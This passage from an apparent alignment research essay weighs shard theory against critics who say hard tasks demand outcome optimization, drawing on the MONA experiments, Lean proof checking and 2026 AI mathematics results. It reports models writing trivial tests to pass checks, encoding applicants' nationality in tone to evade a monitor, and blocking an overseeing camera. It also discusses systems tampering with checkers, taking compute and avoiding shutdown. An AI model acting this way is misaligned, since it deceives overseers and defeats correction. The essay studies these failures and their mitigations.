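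Pernu (2024) argues in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems* that whether a proxy fails depends on how large a system one considers. A drug is a success if one considers only the dopamine system, but a failure if one considers the whole person. John and colleagues agree that every claim of proxy failure presupposes a goal, but they don't think the wider system's goal should always take priority. If a company profits by making its customers addicted, the customers' goals should arguably count for more than the market's.

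Steiner's objection therefore limits the claim that people are subject to Goodhart effects, but doesn't refute it. The claim still holds for cases that are bad under nearly every reasonable description, such as an addiction that makes someone lose their health and family. It may not hold for counting steps on holiday.

### What human failures predict about AI

Optimists can point out that most of these failures are limited. Value capture affects one area of life at a time, and most people are exposed to rankings, sweets and alcohol without losing everything else they care about. People are the minds with contextual values that we know best, so shard theorists can take this as evidence that such values keep Goodhart effects mild.

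Pessimists have three other explanations: people compare few options, they share power with others who can stop them, and most of their options resemble the ones they faced as their values developed. None of these conditions would protect a far more capable AI system. Carlsmith's example of rival utilitarians, who get along only while neither side has unlimited power, illustrates the worry.

AI systems trained to maximize the score in two video games show how much the available options matter. In Breakout, where the player clears a wall of bricks with a ball, the system became very skilful. In the boat race CoastRunners, the system's boat drove in circles to collect the same three power-ups, crashing and on fire, and never finished the race. Steiner attributes the difference to Breakout being too small to offer a perverse way of scoring highly. Both systems had the same kind of objective,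 so the good result in Breakout is little evidence that the objective is safe. Human life may have been more like Breakout until chemists purified drugs and companies designed social media. Ainslie likewise notes that the rewards evolution gave people go out of date when their circumstances change.

Companies also provide some evidence about stronger search, because they search on people's behalf. A company can try many recipes or screen designs and keep whichever sells best, which is best-of-n sampling with human desire as the proxy. John and colleagues cite fast food and deceptive interfaces as results of this kind of selection. These cases show that somebody else's search can overcome a person's contextual values, as Turner conceded about value-child. But because the company selects for sales and the customer would not, the cases don't show that people would do themselves similar harm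 if they could search better.

There is less evidence about how power affects proxy failure. John and colleagues think that proxy failure lasts longest where the people in charge face few constraints, whereas a firm whose targets stop serving it eventually goes bankrupt. They mention the story of a Soviet factory that met a weight target by making one huge nail, but they call it apocryphal.

People may be more vulnerable than AI systems in at least one respect. Addiction develops because the brain keeps learning from its reward signal throughout life. A network that stops learning before release can't develop new cravings this way, though it can still act on whatever it learned in training.

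To separate the explanations, researchers would have to strengthen a person's search without changing their values. They could build an assistant that learns someone's tastes from past ratings and plans their free evenings. It would pick the highest-scoring of five plans for some participants and of five million for others. Some sets of plans would contain only familiar kinds of evening, and others would include plans that no person had thought of. Half of the participants could reject a plan they disliked, while the rest would agree to carry out any safe plan the assistant chose. A month later, the participants would judge how the evenings had gone.

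| If longer lists lead to worse evenings | The likely reason people normally do well |
|---|---|
| only for participants who can't reject plans | Their other values catch the bad ones, as shard theorists expect. |
| even for participants who can reject plans | They normally compare too few options to meet plans that fool them. |
| only when the lists include unfamiliar plans | Their options are normally familiar. |

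If longer lists led to better evenings, the assistant's errors would be too mild to test any of these explanations. The experiment also wouldn't test the role of power, since a bad evening harms few people, and only briefly. Comparing officials who pursue the same target with and without independent auditors would come closer to testing it.

Researchers could run the same comparison on an AI agent by giving it more candidate plans to choose from and turning off its ability to veto them. This would be more directly relevant to the dispute, because researchers can make an AI agent itself search a million times more widely, whereas a person would need a machine to do the extra searching.

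## Whether hard new tasks require optimizing for outcomes

Critics of shard theory argue that an AI system able to do hard new work, such as curing cancer, must search for plans and pick them by their predicted results. People rarely have to compare a million plans because somebody has usually done the job before and can show them how, but nobody can show an AI system how to cure cancer. Searching for plans this way would bring back the Goodhart effects that shard theorists hope contextual values avoid. If the critics are right, an agent that escapes the classical arguments can't do the most valuable work.

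### Tasks without a demonstration

Developers can train an AI system to copy what people do, or let it practise against a known score, as AlphaZero did by playing itself. Where neither is possible, a commenter on Turner's work argued, the system has to plan with its model of the world and optimize against a learned estimate of how good each plan is. The commenter wasn't very worried about this, and thought regularization, which includes penalties such as the KL penalty, could control the estimate's errors if the system had an accurate measure of its own uncertainty. Turner answered that he wasn't arguing against planning with a world model.

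A quantilizer that stays close to ordinary behaviour, however, is unlikely to succeed at a new task that ordinary behaviour almost never accomplishes. Suppose that people's attempts at some problem would succeed once in a trillion tries. A quantilizer that takes those attempts as its base policy, and makes no plan more than 100 times as likely, succeeds at most once in ten billion tries. For it to succeed half the time, its designer would have to let it make some plans 500 billion times as likely. The guaranteed limit on harm would rise by the same factor, so the guarantee would offer little protection.

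Barnett and Gillen give the most detailed version of the argument in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024). They call a task hard if only a tiny share of possible action sequences succeeds, people can describe success but not the steps to it, and the work keeps producing unfamiliar obstacles that call for different skills. Their main example is curing cancer, and they also mention the Manhattan Project and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They conclude that any system capable of such tasks will be approximately consequentialist, meaning that its behaviour is well described as taking actions to reach an outcome.

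One of their reasons concerns computation. Suppose a project meets 20 obstacles in a row, each of which can take ten forms, and the right response to each depends on everything before it. A system that relied on memorized responses would need more than 10^20 of them. A system that has a target outcome, and works out a response when each obstacle appears, needs to work out only 20. Memorized responses also fail when a new kind of obstacle appears. This is a good reason to expect a capable system to choose actions by their results while it works on a task, but not yet a reason to expect it to have goals beyond the task.

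Soares made a related objection to Turner's proposal to reward a model for collecting diamonds. He thinks that training only on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that heads for diamonds. To get a system that can think, the developer would have to add environments that reward thinking, and these would strengthen other aims, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The liking for diamonds might itself split into likings for glittering things, for stones of a certain cut and for being near diamonds. Soares expects this mix of values to change once the system reflects on it, and doubts that the best outcome by the system's final standards would contain much diamond.

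Turner's proposal starts with a pretrained model, which has already learned a lot about the world, so the worry about an unintelligent robot is weaker than it would be for a network trained from scratch. But Soares could reply that pretraining doesn't teach a model to finish a research project that takes years, and that any training that does will reward more than an interest in diamonds. Soares's prediction about the final outcome is less convincing, because he assumes that the system will look for the best outcome by its standards, which Turner denies.

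The two also disagree about what would count as success. MIRI's researchers posed the diamond problem to find out how to aim a mind reliably at one simple target. A system that made a decent amount of diamond but spent most of its resources on other things would fail by that standard, though it would be quite a good result for someone who just wanted diamonds.

### Searching within limits

Barnett and Gillen accept that a system can pursue an outcome within limits, as a chess player tries to win using only legal moves, but they doubt that simple constraints would hold. A system forbidden to make false statements could still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. Forbidding it to leave people with false beliefs works better, but to follow that rule the system again has to predict the results of its actions. Barnett and Gillen expect a system that searches creatively for ways to reach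 its goal to find loopholes in most rules.

How often a system ends up using a loophole depends partly on whether its rule against misleading people affects which plans it thinks of or only filters them afterwards. Suppose that one in a million of the plans a system considers would succeed honestly, and one in 10,000 would succeed by misleading people. If a filter then catches 95% of the misleading plans, 83% of the successful plans that get through are still misleading. If the system's dislike of misleading people also makes it 100 times less likely to think of such plans, the share falls to 5%. Turner claims that minds work in this second way, with values steering the search. The calculation supports him, provided that the system's dislike covers the kinds of deception that the filter misses. If both miss the same kinds, the system will keep thinking of the misleading plans that get through.

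A commenter on Barnett and Gillen's report objected that goals and constraints needn't be fixed. A rule against misleading people could refer to a concept that the system keeps refining as it learns, partly from what people tell it. This could close loopholes that nobody foresaw, but only if the system gives correcting its concept priority over carrying out a plan that the correction would forbid.

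Shard theorists can also reply that a hard task doesn't always need a wide search. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations. If each dial clicks at the right digit, a person can open the lock in at most 100 tries. Without the clicks, they may need to try all ten billion. Much of science is closer to the lock that clicks, because experiments and partial results show whether a project is making progress. But these results are also proxies. A drug that shrinks tumours in mice may not help people, and a system that improves its plan step by step, guided by such results, can end up far from a plan that works.

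### Approving steps before anyone sees the results

Someone other than the system could judge the intermediate steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method of this kind, whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a system to choose the action that maximizes

reward now + expected future rewards.

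MONA teaches it to maximize

reward now + the overseer's approval.

The approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or another model, and must make the forecast without observing what the action led to. If an action secretly sets up a trick that increases reward ten steps later, ordinary training gives that action some of the credit. MONA rewards the action only if the overseer thinks it looks like a good idea.

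Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, with the same rewards for both. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that earned reward by passing them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and programs that did little more than pass them. MONA's programs earned less reward in training but did better on good tests that the model never saw.

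In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through its tone. It described the same finances (an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113) more critically if the applicant was English than if the applicant was Welsh. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely flagged anything. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its performance.

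The third environment is a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. Pushing in one box in 5 steps would earn 0.95, while blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes in 15 steps would earn 1.85, so an agent that looks far enough ahead blocks the camera. An agent trained with MONA did not block it. MONA training also removed the behavior from a policy that already blocked the camera, so its success doesn't depend on the agent never having discovered the trick.

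The method doesn't stop tricks that take a single step, such as special-casing the tests. It also leaves the system with an incentive to make each step look good to the overseer, which is a small version of evaluation-child's problem. The protection disappears if approval depends on results. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval of each summarized application on how well a second, frozen model decided the case. The first model learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the second through the tone of its summary.

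### What foresight costs

Farquhar and colleagues prove that with a perfect overseer, MONA finds the best possible policy. With an expert overseer who judges each action by how well the expert would do afterwards, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Suppose a player has three possible moves, and the expert would win 50%, 60% and 30% of the time after the first, second and third. If the expert usually plays the first move out of habit, MONA improves on the expert by learning to play the second. But even if a brilliant player could win 90% of the time after the third move, MONA would not learn to play it, because the overseer rates each move by how often the expert would win from there.

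This is why Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could hardly have produced "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. They expect the method to allow strongly superhuman performance in some tasks, but not strategies that people can't recognize as good beforehand. They don't recommend it for present systems, because developers can usually still detect and correct those systems' tricks. A forum commenter expected this to remain true of the first AI systems that greatly speed up safety research, and would rather put the effort into other safeguards.

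*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) followed up the grid experiment by replacing the perfect overseer with one that had to learn from examples. Its comparison figures for ordinary training and the perfect overseer come from the original study's data.

| Training | Blocks the camera | Does the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
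| MONA, best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath attributes the low score in the last row to too little training. That agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study. An agent that has barely learned anything won't block the camera to gain reward, but it won't do the task either. The result therefore doesn't show how much safety reduces performance, or whether a learned overseer would stay safe once the agent became competent.

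MONA is a counterexample to the claim that a system can learn a long task only from its results. The overseer needs to know which steps look promising, but not how to finish the task. Barnett and Gillen would reply that this makes people the bottleneck, since they argue that research won't go much faster than it does now if a person has to understand it well enough to direct it. Gillen guesses that better checking tools might make people 20% more accurate at evaluating research by an AI system that was trying to fool them, which he considers far too little. The figure is only a guess, but the difficulty is real, and it grows as the system's abilities move further beyond what its overseers can follow.

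### Graders that are hard to fool

Mathematics is a useful test because a proof can be extremely hard to find but easy to check. People and AI systems can write proofs in the programming language Lean. Its chief architect, de Moura, writes in *Lean* (2026) that it uses a small trusted core to check proofs, and that anyone can export a proof and have it checked independently. The startup Axiom has built a system that translates a problem into Lean and looks for a proof, while a separate checker verifies every step. *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (Axios, 2026) reports that this system has completed proofs of open research problems by itself in about 24 hours.

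A grader's error rate matters more as a task gets harder, because fewer attempts are correct. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are correct if the grader accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

| Correct attempts | Grader accepts 1 wrong answer in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 99.9% |
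| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 50% |

A grader that is wrong once in 1,000 times works well for homework, but if only one attempt in a million solves a problem, it will pass about 1,000 wrong attempts for each correct one. A proof checker makes almost no errors, so developers can generate as many attempts as they like and trust whatever passes. The optimizer's curse depends on errors in the scores, so it has little effect here.

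The checker verifies only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. If a system also translates the problem into Lean, as Axiom's does, it could state an easier problem and prove that, much as the model in the MONA experiment wrote tests that were easy to pass. A mathematician can guard against this by reading the formal statement, which is normally far shorter than the proof. The checker also does not assess whether a result is interesting, readable or properly credited to earlier work. When OpenAI released hundreds of results in October 2026, it promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to improve the citations and exposition of future papers.

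### The mathematical results of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten open problems. Each solution came with a proof in Lean, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI also published Lean versions of proofs from the October release, and a complete check in Lean would catch an error such as a wrong sign.

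The companies have given few details of how they trained such systems. The Decoder described the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as a general reasoning system trained with reinforcement learning, and reported complaints that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's architecture, training data or costs. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and former medallists graded them. One of its developers told Scientific American that a numerical answer is easy to check but a proof is not, since it can be mostly right and still contain errors. Another developer described the training only as rewarding good behaviour and penalizing bad.

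OpenAI gave a little more detail about a later model that it tried on First Proof, a set of research problems. In the company's account of its submissions, OpenAI researcher James Lee wrote that the training was meant to make the model think more rigorously over many hours. The model solved two problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training went on. People helped a little, sometimes by suggesting that it retry an approach, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts.

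These accounts show that reinforcement learning contributed to the models' ability, but not that rewards for results were necessary. Each step of a proof can be judged for rigour, so a developer could reward rigour one step at a time. To find out whether rewards for results are needed, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same problems, one rewarded for finished proofs and the other for steps that looked promising to an overseer, and compare them on open problems. Even the copy rewarded for results would start with what it had learned from imitating human mathematicians.

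The results do count against the stronger claim, which some people read into the argument, that only an agent with far-reaching goals can do anything new. A model that answers one prompt and stops has produced mathematics that nobody could have demonstrated to it. Barnett and Gillen could fairly reply that few of these problems resemble a project lasting years, in which a system has to run experiments, acquire resources and deal with opponents. But their list includes the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so at least some of the work they had in mind may require less optimizing for outcomes than they supposed.

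The results also don't show that optimizing for outcomes is safe whenever the grader is exact. An exact grader ensures that the answer is right, but doesn't limit how the system gets it. A system optimizing to find a proof could take computing power that belongs to someone else, and a system optimizing to have its proof accepted could interfere with the checker, as coding agents have interfered with tests. Checking the proof on another machine prevents the interference but not the theft. The results do support the narrower conclusion that a very hard search for a proof doesn't bring back Goodhart's law if the system can do little except write and someone else checks what it writes.

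### Work that has no proof checker

Most valuable work has no such checker. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% in October 2026. It suggests that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work partly because they favour tasks that are easy to grade.

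*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard on any task, although the best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

A model that can't tell its own work from something better is a poor grader of plans. If it generated a thousand research plans and chose the one it rated highest, it would be selecting partly for whatever makes it overrate its own work. The contrast with mathematics therefore fits the view that strong search helps only as far as the grader is accurate. The contrast doesn't prove that view, because Epoch's tasks also require models to gather context and use tools, and models may have had less practice at such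 tasks. The gap may also close quickly, given how much the best score rose in a month.

Developers who want similar progress on open-ended work will be tempted to reward whatever results they can measure, such as citations, sales or the approval of a reviewing model. The critics' argument is most worrying in practice for this kind of work. Strong optimization is fairly safe when the grader is exact, but the commercial pressure to optimize is just as great when the grader is poor.

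### Training, single plans and the whole future

During training, a developer can reward a system for its results or for steps that someone judges to be good. MONA shows that this judgement can be enough when people recognize a good step before they see where it leads. Experts would have rejected a discovery like AlphaGo's Move 37, so a system has to learn such strategies from results. The claim that hard new tasks require optimizing for outcomes therefore holds in training for the most surprising strategies, but nobody knows how much valuable work depends on them.

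The claim that hard new tasks require optimizing for outcomes holds more generally for a single plan. Whatever an agent values, it can't get past an unfamiliar obstacle without predicting where its options lead and choosing accordingly. MONA doesn't change this, because a system that learned from approval can still plan ahead. An agent with contextual values can also plan ahead, since it cares about solving the problem while working on it. During that work, it faces the optimizer's curse like any other planner.

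The argument doesn't require an agent to optimize the whole future, and Barnett and Gillen say explicitly that a powerful system need not pursue its goal "by any means necessary". A forum reader asked Gillen whether great capability implies having one goal in every context, or only being able to work towards goals that vary with the context. Gillen more or less accepted that it implies only the ability, though he expects pressure towards a single goal. Another reader insisted that a system either steers reality strongly and persistently or is no use for the hardest problems. This confuses what a system can do with what it habitually does, since a surgeon who can operate for twelve hours does so only when a patient needs it.

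A goal that ends with the task can still do a lot of damage if the task is long enough. Curing cancer would take a system years, and in that time it would have reasons to gather money and computing power and to avoid being switched off. If its designers fixed the measure of success at the start and never revised it, the project would nearly meet the conditions of Marklund and colleagues' theorem on outcome objectives. The measure would also be far less exact than a proof checker. A clinical trial records only some of what matters to patients, and it takes years to show whether they live longer. Until then, the system would choose thousands of steps based on estimates that nobody could yet check.
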